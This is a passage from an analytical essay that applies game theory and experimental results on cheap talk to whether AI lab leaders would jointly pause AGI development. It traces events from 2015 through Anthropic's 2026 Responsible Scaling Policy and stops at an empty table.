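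Altman's "light cone" remark fits the prisoner's dilemma well, but OpenAI's promise to help a careful competitor does not, because standing aside while someone else wins is the worst outcome in that game. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma would keep praising cooperation after 2022, but would drop any voluntary commitment once it threatened their position. If a rival paused, they would keep going, and only penalties would stop them.

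Penalties might be unnecessary if lab heads have misjudged their own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that people who favour racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they may overestimate what the winner gains and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A lab head persuaded by this might change his mind about racing even if the rules stayed the same.

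A third possibility is that each lab wants to slow down only once it is ahead. Hassabis's March 2022 remarks about a pause fit this reading, because he didn't mention any rivals, and a lab that pauses alone needs a lead to avoid being overtaken. Altman's 2015 wish to slow down the "bad guys" and speed up the "good guys" also fits. The best evidence against this reading is again the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing when it was behind.

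Slowing down while ahead can be rational. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A lab could therefore race hard while behind and still sincerely intend to stop once it was ahead. If labs followed this strategy after 2022, they would call for restraint when ahead and justify hurrying otherwise.

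A lab that delays its pause may need a longer one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the time safety research needs to catch up is the gap between capability and safety divided by the speed of safety research. If safety research moves half as fast as development at full speed, a lab that has gone one year too far must wait two years, and three years of checking would make up for 18 months of excess development. In the same equilibrium, tied firms pause together only while the gap is fairly small, and they race once it passes a certain point. A lab that says it will stop when it gets close may therefore be planning to stop when stopping is least attractive.

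Finally, the remarks may have been aimed at recruits, regulators or the public. Musk told colleagues that "the whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent, which supports this view. But Altman also told Musk privately that the new lab would support regulation, and Hassabis spent years seeking independent directors for DeepMind in talks that outsiders didn't know about. If the remarks were mainly for an audience, then after 2022 lab heads would emphasise caution to legislators and speed to investors, and they would support regulation in general while opposing particular bills.

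This explanation is compatible with each of the other three, because a speaker can have an audience in mind and still mean what he says. It explains why someone spoke but is little help in predicting what he would do if a rival stopped.

The two labs may also have had different payoffs. The assurance game fits Hassabis's remarks better than Altman's, which are closer to slowing down while ahead. If one lab has assurance payoffs but the other prefers to win alone, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first will race too once it realises this.

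### Why a sincere promise can be worthless

Even if Hassabis preferred mutual restraint to winning, it is unclear whether saying so could help, because a rival who intended to race might say the same. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about the stag hunt in 1990.

In an assurance game, each lab might get 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. Lab A then does better if lab B restrains, whatever A itself intends to do. If A races, it gets 3 rather than 2, and if A restrains, it gets 4 rather than 0. Either way, A gains by persuading B to restrain, so it will promise restraint even if it intends to race. B knows this, so it learns nothing from the promise.

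*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties a message can have. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the assurance game, a promise of restraint is self-committing, since a lab that expects its rival to hold back gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing, but it isn't self-signaling. In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise has neither property.

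Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that Aumann's argument was strong but suspected that talk would still do "a good deal" to get the hunters to cooperate on the stag. They thought that people start with the ordinary meaning of what they hear and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. If lab A expects lab B to believe its promise, A's best choice is to keep it. If B understands this, it has a reason to believe A. The two labs could reason this way, but the logic doesn't require them to.

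They gave an example that closely resembles an offer to slow down together, in which one of two competing companies tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." A company that planned to cheat would say the same thing, because it would profit if its competitor cut output. Yet competition law discourages such conversations, and experiments generally support the worry that they help companies collude.

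### What happened when people played the game

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's argument in experiments with 252 students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds, each with a randomly drawn partner. In the version with messages, one player in each pair filled in a note saying which move they intended to make, and then both chose. One of the games had payoffs of 90, 80, 70 and 50, which is the 4, 3, 2, 0 game on a different scale.

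Both players cooperated in 21 percent of pairs without messages and in 84 percent of pairs when one of them sent a message. Senders promised to cooperate 112 times and did so 107 times. Aumann's argument implies that messages should have made no difference.

In another treatment, which gave a lone cooperator only 10, the sender had to choose a move before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. Senders still promised to cooperate 82 percent of the time, but both players cooperated in only 38 percent of pairs, compared with 88 percent when the message came first. Two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, and two soon stopped almost entirely.

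*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports more support for Aumann. Its 160 subjects in Manchester played by computer and met a different partner in every round. In the sessions with communication, both players announced their intentions at the same time. One of the games had payoffs of 1,000, 900, 700 and 0, so a player who meant to break a promise still wanted the partner to cooperate. Pairs agreed to cooperate 130 times, but both players cooperated in only 32 of those cases, or 25 percent.

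In a second game, a player who chose the safe move got 800 whatever the partner did, so had nothing to gain by misleading the partner. Both players kept their word in 137 of 148 agreements to cooperate, or 93 percent. People had played the two games in much the same way when they could not communicate. The difference when they could communicate suggests that players understood the temptation Aumann described and discounted promises when it was present.

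Aumann is not necessarily right whenever that temptation exists. Charness ran the 1,000, 900, 700, 0 game in Barcelona with a written message from one player, and both players cooperated in 101 of 120 pairs. He suggested several possible reasons why the result differed from Manchester's. A promise may be easier to interpret when only one person makes it, a handwritten note may seem more sincere than a line on a screen, and students in the two cities may have expected different things of their fellow students.

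Lab leaders are more like the Manchester players in that several of them talk at once. They also have competing projects under way when they speak, which resembles choosing first and promising afterwards. Hassabis's 2022 remark is more like a promise made before the choice, because it was about what to do later, in the gray zone. But he would have years to change his mind, compared with minutes for a student in Barcelona.

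The students could also see the payoffs, which no lab leader can. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 senders promised to cooperate, but only seven of the 71 did. Promises to cooperate were common in both games, at 79 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and 93 percent in the 4, 3, 2, 0 game. Suppose a lab head thinks a rival is equally likely to have either set of payoffs, and that rivals make promises at these rates. Hearing the rival promise restraint should raise his estimate of the chance that the rival has assurance-game payoffs from 50 percent to about 54 percent. Talk can help labs that already know they both prefer to stop together, but it is weak evidence that they share that preference.

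Rivals would learn more from a commitment that a lab could not easily reverse. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety. OpenAI took a small step in this direction by having its investors sign agreements that put the Charter first, but most remarks in the table were not binding on anyone.

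### How a few determined racers can start a race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that don't know each other's payoffs. Most types of government would rather that neither side armed, but a small fraction would arm whatever the other did. The paper shows that even a tiny fraction of such types can make an arms race certain.

Suppose that 5 percent of lab heads would race no matter what. Another 10 percent would rather not, but would race if they saw at least a 5 percent chance that their rival was racing. Now 15 percent race, which is enough to alarm those who would have tolerated a 10 percent chance, and so on. A lab with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 can tolerate a chance of up to one third, so it joins in once more than a third are racing. Whether racing spreads that far depends on how many lab heads there are at each level of caution. If nobody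 else would start racing at a 15 percent chance, it stops at 15 percent.

Communication can nearly eliminate the danger if determined racers are rare enough. In Baliga and Sjöström's simplified example, a government can send a dovish or a hawkish message. Both the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments send the dovish message to make the other side less likely to arm. A government with a middling willingness to arm sends the hawkish one, because it mostly wants to know what the other side will do so it can match it.

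This makes friendly remarks from lab leaders hard to interpret. In such an equilibrium, a warm public statement rules out the people in the middle, but not someone determined to win. Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of both sincere and insincere doves. They consider Britain sincere in 1912, when Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany stop building warships for a year. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain that he did not intend to respect.

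### Four rivals instead of one

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a lab facing one rival should restrain if it is at least 67 percent sure that the rival will. If it faces four independent rivals, as in the example of the Partnership on AI's founding companies, and any one of them could spoil restraint, it must be about 90 percent sure of each. With six rivals, it must be about 93 percent sure of each.

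Independence is a pessimistic assumption. If the four watch each other closely enough that either all of them stop or none does, 67 percent is enough again. A common rule or a shared monitoring system would help in this way, even if it made no individual lab more trustworthy.

The trust required also depends on whether one lab that keeps racing is enough to make restraint fail. If restraint could survive one defector among the four, because that lab was too far behind to matter, the required trust in each would fall from 90 percent to about 71 percent. Someone would still have to decide which labs are that far behind.

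According to UChicago Harris, each firm in the Bueno de Mesquita model also shifts a larger share of its resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. OpenAI and Anthropic each began partly because their founders worried about how an existing lab would handle AGI. If the model is right, adding a lab, even a careful one, can make the whole field less careful before anyone asks a lab to stop.

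### When labs disagree about the danger

The calculations so far use the same risk estimate for every lab. In the simple model from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game when the risk passes 10 percent. Suppose one lab head puts the risk at 5 percent and another at 25 percent. The more worried one will stop if he sees at least a one-in-three chance that his rival will stop too. But the less worried one is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever his rival does, so both race.

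According to the post, Amodei and Musk have estimated the risk at 10 percent or more. Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is probably "non-negligible". Those answers are too vague to show whether either man's estimate is above or below the threshold. Even a precise estimate wouldn't be enough, since none of them has said how much worse he thinks a catastrophe would be than losing the race.

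A harder problem arises if each leader thinks his own lab is the careful one. For example, both might put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent if their own lab builds AGI and 30 percent if the other does. If winning is worth 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9 and nobody building AGI 0, each expects 0.5 from racing alone, −1.45 from an even race and −3.4 from holding back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each expects to do better by racing whatever the other does. If both instead accepted the average risk of 17.5 percent whichever lab won, racing alone would be worth −0.75, which is worse than both holding back. They would then be in an assurance game, where each does better by holding back if he thinks the other is more than about 52 percent likely to do the same.

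Two lab heads who both fear AGI can still have no interest in restraint, just because each trusts himself more than the other. The OpenAI founders' private messages suggest that this was a real problem. Musk and Sutskever feared what Hassabis would do with AGI, and Sutskever feared what Musk would do with it. An outside assessment of each lab's safety work might have done more to make a pause possible than another statement of goodwill.

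### Which remarks survive

Lab leaders spoke in public hundreds of times before 2023, and people who write about a pause look for the few occasions when the leaders mentioned one. The person who posted the podcast excerpts in *DeepMind* chose the passages that seemed noteworthy. The speakers' remarks on the Asilomar panel were mixed, and Bostrom, for one, doubted that an agreement would come, but the Trustless Computing Association introduced its transcription by claiming that they mostly agreed on the "crucial and urgent need" for international governance.

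Speakers' control over the Asilomar videos was probably a smaller problem, because the Future of Life Institute said at the time that it expected to post almost everything.

Searching for favourable remarks makes each one weaker evidence. Suppose a leader who would really pause says so in one interview out of ten, and a leader who never would says so in one out of fifty. A randomly chosen interview with the first leader is five times as likely to contain such a remark as one with the second. But a search of fifty interviews with each leader will almost certainly find at least one such remark from the first, and has about a 64 percent chance of finding one from the second. The search is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to find a remark from the leader who would pause.

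Three of the nine rows in the table are remarks by Hassabis, and this problem affects them less because he returned to the subject over several years. For Altman, the evidence before 2023 is mostly one essay and some private messages. The table includes no head of a Chinese lab, and Zuckerberg, the best-known American sceptic, argued against slowing down. The preferences of Zuckerberg and the Chinese lab heads mattered as much as Hassabis's because one determined competitor could restart the race.

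## November 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT, the pause letter and the first test

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In a staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users after five days. Until then, lab leaders had talked about holding back when they had little business to lose. In March 2023, with Google and OpenAI competing for the new market, an open letter asked every lab to stop training more powerful models for six months.

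### A hurried release and a false rumour

According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because it had heard that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. The rumour was false. Anthropic had built a chatbot, Claude, but says it was keeping it for safety research. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Amodei has repeatedly said his company had Claude first.

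If both accounts are right, OpenAI raced against a lab that was holding back. That can happen in either game, so the episode doesn't show which one the labs were playing. Anthropic had not announced that it was holding Claude back, so its restraint could not reassure anyone. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, on the same day. Altman later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). OpenAI must therefore have had GPT-4 by mid-September 2022, and it launched ChatGPT on an older model while it tested the new one. Although OpenAI was careful with its most capable system, releasing ChatGPT on the weaker one was enough to change what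 Google did.

### Google's response

Google had kept its chatbots away from the general public, but on 6 February 2023 it announced one called Bard. In an interview dated the same day, Hassabis said DeepMind was now working to compete with ChatGPT (Fulterer, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, 2023). Less than four weeks earlier, TIME had published his advice against moving fast and breaking things.

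Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, told the Senate subcommittee that the contest over search engines had "forced Alphabet to rush out products and deemphasize safety". The dates support his claim that Alphabet rushed, but he gave no evidence from inside Google that it had deemphasized safety.

On 20 April Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. TIME describes this as part of a reshuffle that followed ChatGPT's success. That spring Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

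Hassabis had once wanted the whole field to work as a single large team. The merger gave him such a team within Google, but its job was to compete. Alphabet already owned both labs, so the merger did not reduce the number of companies that would have to agree to a pause. It probably made it harder for Hassabis to pause on his own. Before the April merger, he could have asked to pause DeepMind while Google Brain carried on. Afterwards, pausing his lab would have halted most of Google's work on large models, and Pichai would have had far more reason to refuse.

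### Altman's essay of February 2023

OpenAI published Altman's plan for AGI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, on 24 February 2023. He defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and wrote that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential. He thought it was neither possible nor desirable to stop AGI development forever.

He gave the stop-and-assist clause one sentence, describing it as about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them" late in the development of AGI. He presented it as part of a structure that gave OpenAI good incentives, along with the cap on investors' returns and a nonprofit that could override the business. He left out the Charter's conditions on who qualified and its two-year trigger, and he didn't say whether any competitor was close to triggering the clause.

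Altman was more definite about checks on releases than about limits on training. He wrote that labs should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised details later that year. He added that it might "at some point" be important to have outside review before training began, and for "the most advanced efforts" to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He also thought it would probably be important for AGI developers to coordinate to slow down at "critical junctures", and that society might need time to adapt even if the labs didn't need it to make the systems safe.

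This conditional restraint goes further than his 2015 essay, in which he wanted rules to slow down the "bad guys", because it would have the leading labs slow down together. But he did not compare slowing down together with winning alone, or say how to tell when "some point" or a "critical juncture" had arrived.

A limit on the growth of computing power could also have been a larger sacrifice than a short pause. Suppose the computing power used for the largest models would otherwise quadruple every year. If labs paused for six months and then returned to that rate, they would be using twice the starting amount one year after the pause began, and eight times after two years. If they instead agreed to no more than double it each year, they would be using at most twice the starting amount after one year and four times after two.

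Altman also argued in the essay for releasing models early. He thought a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one, because people and governments could learn from weaker systems while the stakes were low. He admitted that releases might speed up "an unsafe race", and wrote that OpenAI would change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits. Google had announced Bard 18 days earlier, so ChatGPT's release had already sped up a competitor. Altman didn't discuss whether this race was unsafe.

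### What the pause letter asked

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. It quotes Altman's sentence about what might be important "at some point" and adds, "We agree. That point is now."

The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The labs would use the time to work with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Labs could still sell their existing products and do other research.

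The letter had collected 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning; Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, a maker of image generators; and three research scientists at DeepMind. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

The organisers thought the lab leaders were in an assurance game, though they didn't use the term. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they wrote that the leaders "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to continue, which a public commitment by all the labs would relieve. They also argued that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that might be uncontrollable, which implies that racing alone has a low payoff.

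The letter is the nearest thing to a direct test of what the leaders had said before 2023, because it asked the labs to stop together. A lab head in an assurance game could have replied that his lab would stop if certain others did.

The letter was still a flawed test. Its organisers suggested using computing power to decide which models counted as more powerful than GPT-4, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much it used for GPT-4, so its competitors could not know the threshold. The letter also didn't say which labs were the key actors.

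The proposed limit was also much stricter for OpenAI than for other labs. Google and Anthropic had released nothing as capable as GPT-4, so they could have kept improving their models up to that level while OpenAI paused. The organisers wrote that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but it might have been long enough for the second-place lab to do so. OpenAI therefore had a competitive reason to refuse. Google's refusal is harder to explain, because it would have gained on its main rival.

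### Google asks who else would stop

Pichai answered first, in a podcast interview on 31 March. He said he wasn't sure how a company would carry out such a pause. When an interviewer suggested that he could just email his engineers, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he saw no way to pause effectively without governments.

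Pichai's objection was that he worried about being the only one to stop, which is consistent with conditional restraint. It is equally consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, as was Musk's similar remark in 2017. Pichai agreed with the spirit of the letter, but he never said that Google would pause if OpenAI did.

Hassabis explained his refusal to Mallaby in much stronger terms. He asked who would have stopped apart from the people who signed, and who would have monitored the pause. He said that "you need the whole world to pause, including China". These objections are only partly fair, because the letter called for verification and for all key actors to take part. But it didn't say who would do the checking, and no Chinese lab had offered to join.

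Those objections are about trust. In terms of the threshold belief, Hassabis thought the chance that everyone else would really stop was too low, and inspections could have raised it. Anyone who wanted a pause on the right terms could have made the same objections. In 2017, though, Hassabis had asked only for the most capable groups to agree, and he told Mallaby there was still "some hope" because the leading actors were few and all knew each other. If a few leaders were enough to give him hope, it isn't obvious why a six-month pause needed the whole world to take part.

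His remaining objection would apply even if everyone joined a pause. He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a talented programmer in his parents' garage might have the computing power of a data centre. The race would then involve a crowd of "random actors" instead of a few developers who knew one another, and he thought it would be even worse.

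This lowers R, the payoff from mutual restraint in the assurance game. If R falls from 4 to 2.5, it is below the 3 that a lab gets from racing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If R falls below 2, both labs would rather race together than pause together. Monitoring wouldn't help then, because the leaders wouldn't want the pause even if they trusted each other completely.

The argument is a good one against a ten-year pause, but the letter asked for six months. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it would grow 32-fold in ten years but only about 19 percent in six months. It would grow about 2.8-fold in three years, the time Hassabis had suggested in 2017 for checking systems, so his objection counts more heavily against his own earlier idea than against the letter. A long ban on large training runs would also reduce demand for the best chips, which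 might lead manufacturers to improve them more slowly.

Hassabis could have made a better defence by saying that it was too early to pause. In 2022 he had spoken of pausing in the gray zone, when systems might have truly original ideas or set themselves problems, and GPT-4 did neither. A pause in 2023 might also have been harder to repeat when it mattered more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little. He wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development altogether.

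### Altman and Amodei decline

On 13 April, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He agreed with parts of it (Newsio, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders*, 2023). An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Altman said OpenAI wasn't and would not be "for some time" (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). He also thought the letter left out safety issues raised by OpenAI's work on top of GPT-4.

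Altman's objection was about the kind of pause, not who would join it. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) covers a related claim Altman made that month. If progress no longer came mainly from larger models, a limit based on size would miss much of it. But Altman didn't say where a pause was needed instead, so his criticism left OpenAI free to carry on.

He told the Senate subcommittee under oath on 16 May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. He preferred requiring models to meet safety standards over pausing for a fixed period, and he asked what would happen when a six-month pause ended. He expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to stop because it had found something it didn't understand, but he said this had not happened yet.

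OpenAI was therefore planning to do much of what the letter asked. The six-month pause it proposed would have ended in late September, and by Altman's account OpenAI would not start on GPT-5 before mid-November. But he didn't offer this as a pause for others to match, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it. The company could also have trained a model stronger than GPT-4 under another name.

Google did not slow down in response. On 10 May it had announced that its next large model, Gemini, was already in training, and in December it unveiled the finished model as a competitor to GPT-4. This is only weak evidence that Google wouldn't stop if its main rival did, because Google was behind and couldn't confirm that OpenAI was waiting. A lab that planned to slow down only if it was ahead would also have kept going in Google's position.

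Amodei's reasons are harder to establish. Anthropic argued that some safety research requires the most capable models, which would be a reason to keep training them even if every lab offered to stop. But this was a weak objection to the proposed pause, which would have let Anthropic keep building models up to GPT-4's level. In its March essay on safety, the company also wrote that if making advanced AI safe proved impossible, it would try to alert the world so that institutions could prevent its development. So Anthropic was willing in principle to see AI development stop, but it wanted evidence of danger first.

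None of these leaders replied with an offer to pause if specific competitors did the same. Such an offer would have carried little risk, because the others were unlikely to accept it. Its absence is some evidence against the view that the labs were in an assurance game, in which each would prefer to pause if the others did. The leaders may not have wanted a pause even if their competitors joined. Or they may have thought AGI was too far away for a pause to be worth much. In that case they had not gone back on their statements from before 2023, which were about the period close to AGI.

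### Musk signs and starts a lab

Musk signed the letter. He had incorporated an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date. In April he told Fox News that he wanted to build a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT. He announced xAI in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November.

Competing until everyone has to stop fits what Musk told the governors in 2017, but he set up xAI before he could know how the labs would answer the letter. He was also far behind. He had no model that the pause would have interrupted, and six months without progress at OpenAI would have helped him catch up. His signature is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done if he had been ahead.

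xAI didn't break the letter's terms by building Grok, which was weaker than GPT-4. But it added another lab that the others would have to trust. Musk had done much the same in 2015, when he and Altman discussed an open letter on regulation while planning OpenAI.

### Licences, a statement and a forum

The lab leaders were more willing to cooperate when they weren't asked to stop. At the May hearing, Altman proposed that the US government require licences and testing for developing and releasing models above "a threshold of capabilities". When Senator Lindsey Graham asked, Altman said an agency should issue the licences and be able to revoke them. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, favoured rules for particular uses of AI rather than a new agency. She and Altman both rejected a moratorium, according to CryptoSlate.

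Development licences could have limited the pace, because an agency could have refused to allow a training run. Altman also had a partial answer to Hassabis's question about who would monitor the world. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, and argued that the chip supply chain and US power over the companies would let the United States set standards that other countries would have to work with.

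Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever asking Congress to regulate them. The licences Altman asked for would have bound his own company, but like earlier calls for regulation, his request is consistent with either game. On 24 May, eight days after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI law being drafted there. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Congress never created the licences. When Altman returned to the Senate in 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI efforts, according to Fortune (2025).

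On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. Fortune (2023) observed that the statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter Altman had criticised for lacking nuance.

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had thought hard about signing and would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because people such as LeCun were saying there was nothing to worry about, and he wanted credible researchers to contradict them. The statement did help with that, since lab leaders who had said little about extinction were now on record that it was a serious possibility. But it contained no proposal, so the signatories could go on racing without breaking any commitment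 made in it.

On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to support safety research, agree on good practices and share information with governments. Its members were close to what Hassabis had in 2017 called the most capable groups, and there were far fewer of them than in the Partnership on AI. The companies could have used the forum to negotiate a slowdown, but they did not give it that task. In October, they and several philanthropists announced a fund of just over $10 million for outside safety research, about a thousandth of the $10 billion that Microsoft had reportedly agreed in January to invest in OpenAI.

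None of the four companies announced that it was delaying a training run because of the statement, the testimony or the forum. Anthropic released Claude 2 two weeks before the forum began, and OpenAI released a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 in November.

### OpenAI's board approaches Anthropic

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days the directors asked Amodei whether he would replace Altman and whether Anthropic might merge with OpenAI. He declined both, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), which cited two people who had heard about the talks.

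The Information, which broke the story, said it was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to any serious discussion, as quoted in CoinDesk's *FTX-Backed Anthropic’s CEO Declined OpenAI's Merger Offer* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was interested and then decided against it. Sutskever was speaking about two years later, but he was under oath and had been on the board that approached Anthropic, so the approach itself is well established. How far the talks went is still unclear.

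None of these reports mentions the Charter, though a merger would have combined two of the leading labs, as the Charter might have done in the right circumstances. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* describes the merger idea as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to become chief executive, and the urgent search for a new leader is enough to explain the approach. The Charter's clause also didn't fit the situation, because Anthropic was still behind OpenAI in November 2023.

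Nothing public shows that the directors wanted a merger in order to slow the race, though concern about racing may have made Anthropic a natural choice. Helen Toner, another of the directors who removed Altman, had co-written a paper published that October that praised Anthropic for holding Claude back and contrasted this with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Altman had objected to the paper.

The episode tested Altman's claim in February that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and could override the interests of the business. The board had the legal power to dismiss him and perhaps to give the company to a competitor. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. If the board ever invoked the stop-and-assist clause, it would have to persuade the same employees to help a competitor build AGI first.

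## 2024 to 2026: promises to slow down if others do

None of the lab leaders answered the 2023 pause letter by offering to stop if particular competitors did. Over the next three years, their companies published policies for handling dangerous models, some of which include promises that depend on how competitors behave. The leaders also spoke more openly about which rivals they trusted and what kind of competition they thought they were in.

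### Promises that did not depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise applied whatever other companies did. But each company chose its own thresholds, so one that wanted to continue developing a model could set them high.

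Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

In both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing if its rival races. A lab would therefore promise to hold back whatever its rivals did only if it expected to lose little by it, or hoped that its example would change what they did. Anthropic had both reasons. In a post explaining its later changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.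 In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons and found the cost reasonable. Some other companies added similar filters.

This is good evidence that labs will match one another's safety measures when doing so requires only a small sacrifice. A filter that blocks questions about weapons costs money and annoys some customers, but a company can use one without falling behind its competitors. Months of delay near AGI would be a much larger sacrifice.

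### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI added a provision about competitors when it revised its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. Under the framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But if another developer releases a system this capable without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself.

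OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

In its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI shortened the provision to "we may adjust our requirements" and listed the conditions in the next sentence. Fortune (2025) reports that critics focused on the shorter line. The conditions would prevent OpenAI from abandoning its safeguards as soon as a competitor did, but the line read alone sounds as if OpenAI would do so.

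The provision fits an assurance game slightly better than a prisoner's dilemma. A lab in an assurance game keeps its safeguards as long as its rival does and loosens them if the rival loosens first, which is roughly what OpenAI described. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would want to loosen them without waiting, but it might still promise to wait, since it loses little by promising and can change the policy later.

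OpenAI made no matching promise to become more careful if a competitor did. If Google paused for six months, the provision would not require OpenAI to slow down or strengthen its safeguards. The provision also concerns the level of protection, not the speed of development, so OpenAI could develop AI at full speed without ever using it.

The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's are at 8. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. If the competitor later falls to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2.

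The condition about overall risk should stop this, but whether it does depends on how OpenAI measures the added risk. Suppose a competitor's unprotected model gives a terrorist group a 10 percent chance of carrying out an attack, and an equally unprotected model from OpenAI would raise that to 11 percent. OpenAI might reasonably call one percentage point a small increase. If four more labs reasoned the same way and each added a point, the chance would reach 15 percent, although no single lab's increase looked large. OpenAI's own safety advisers would assess the risk, and its leadership would make the final decision.

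### Anthropic ties delay to its lead

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to hold back regardless of rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

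An appendix contains promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
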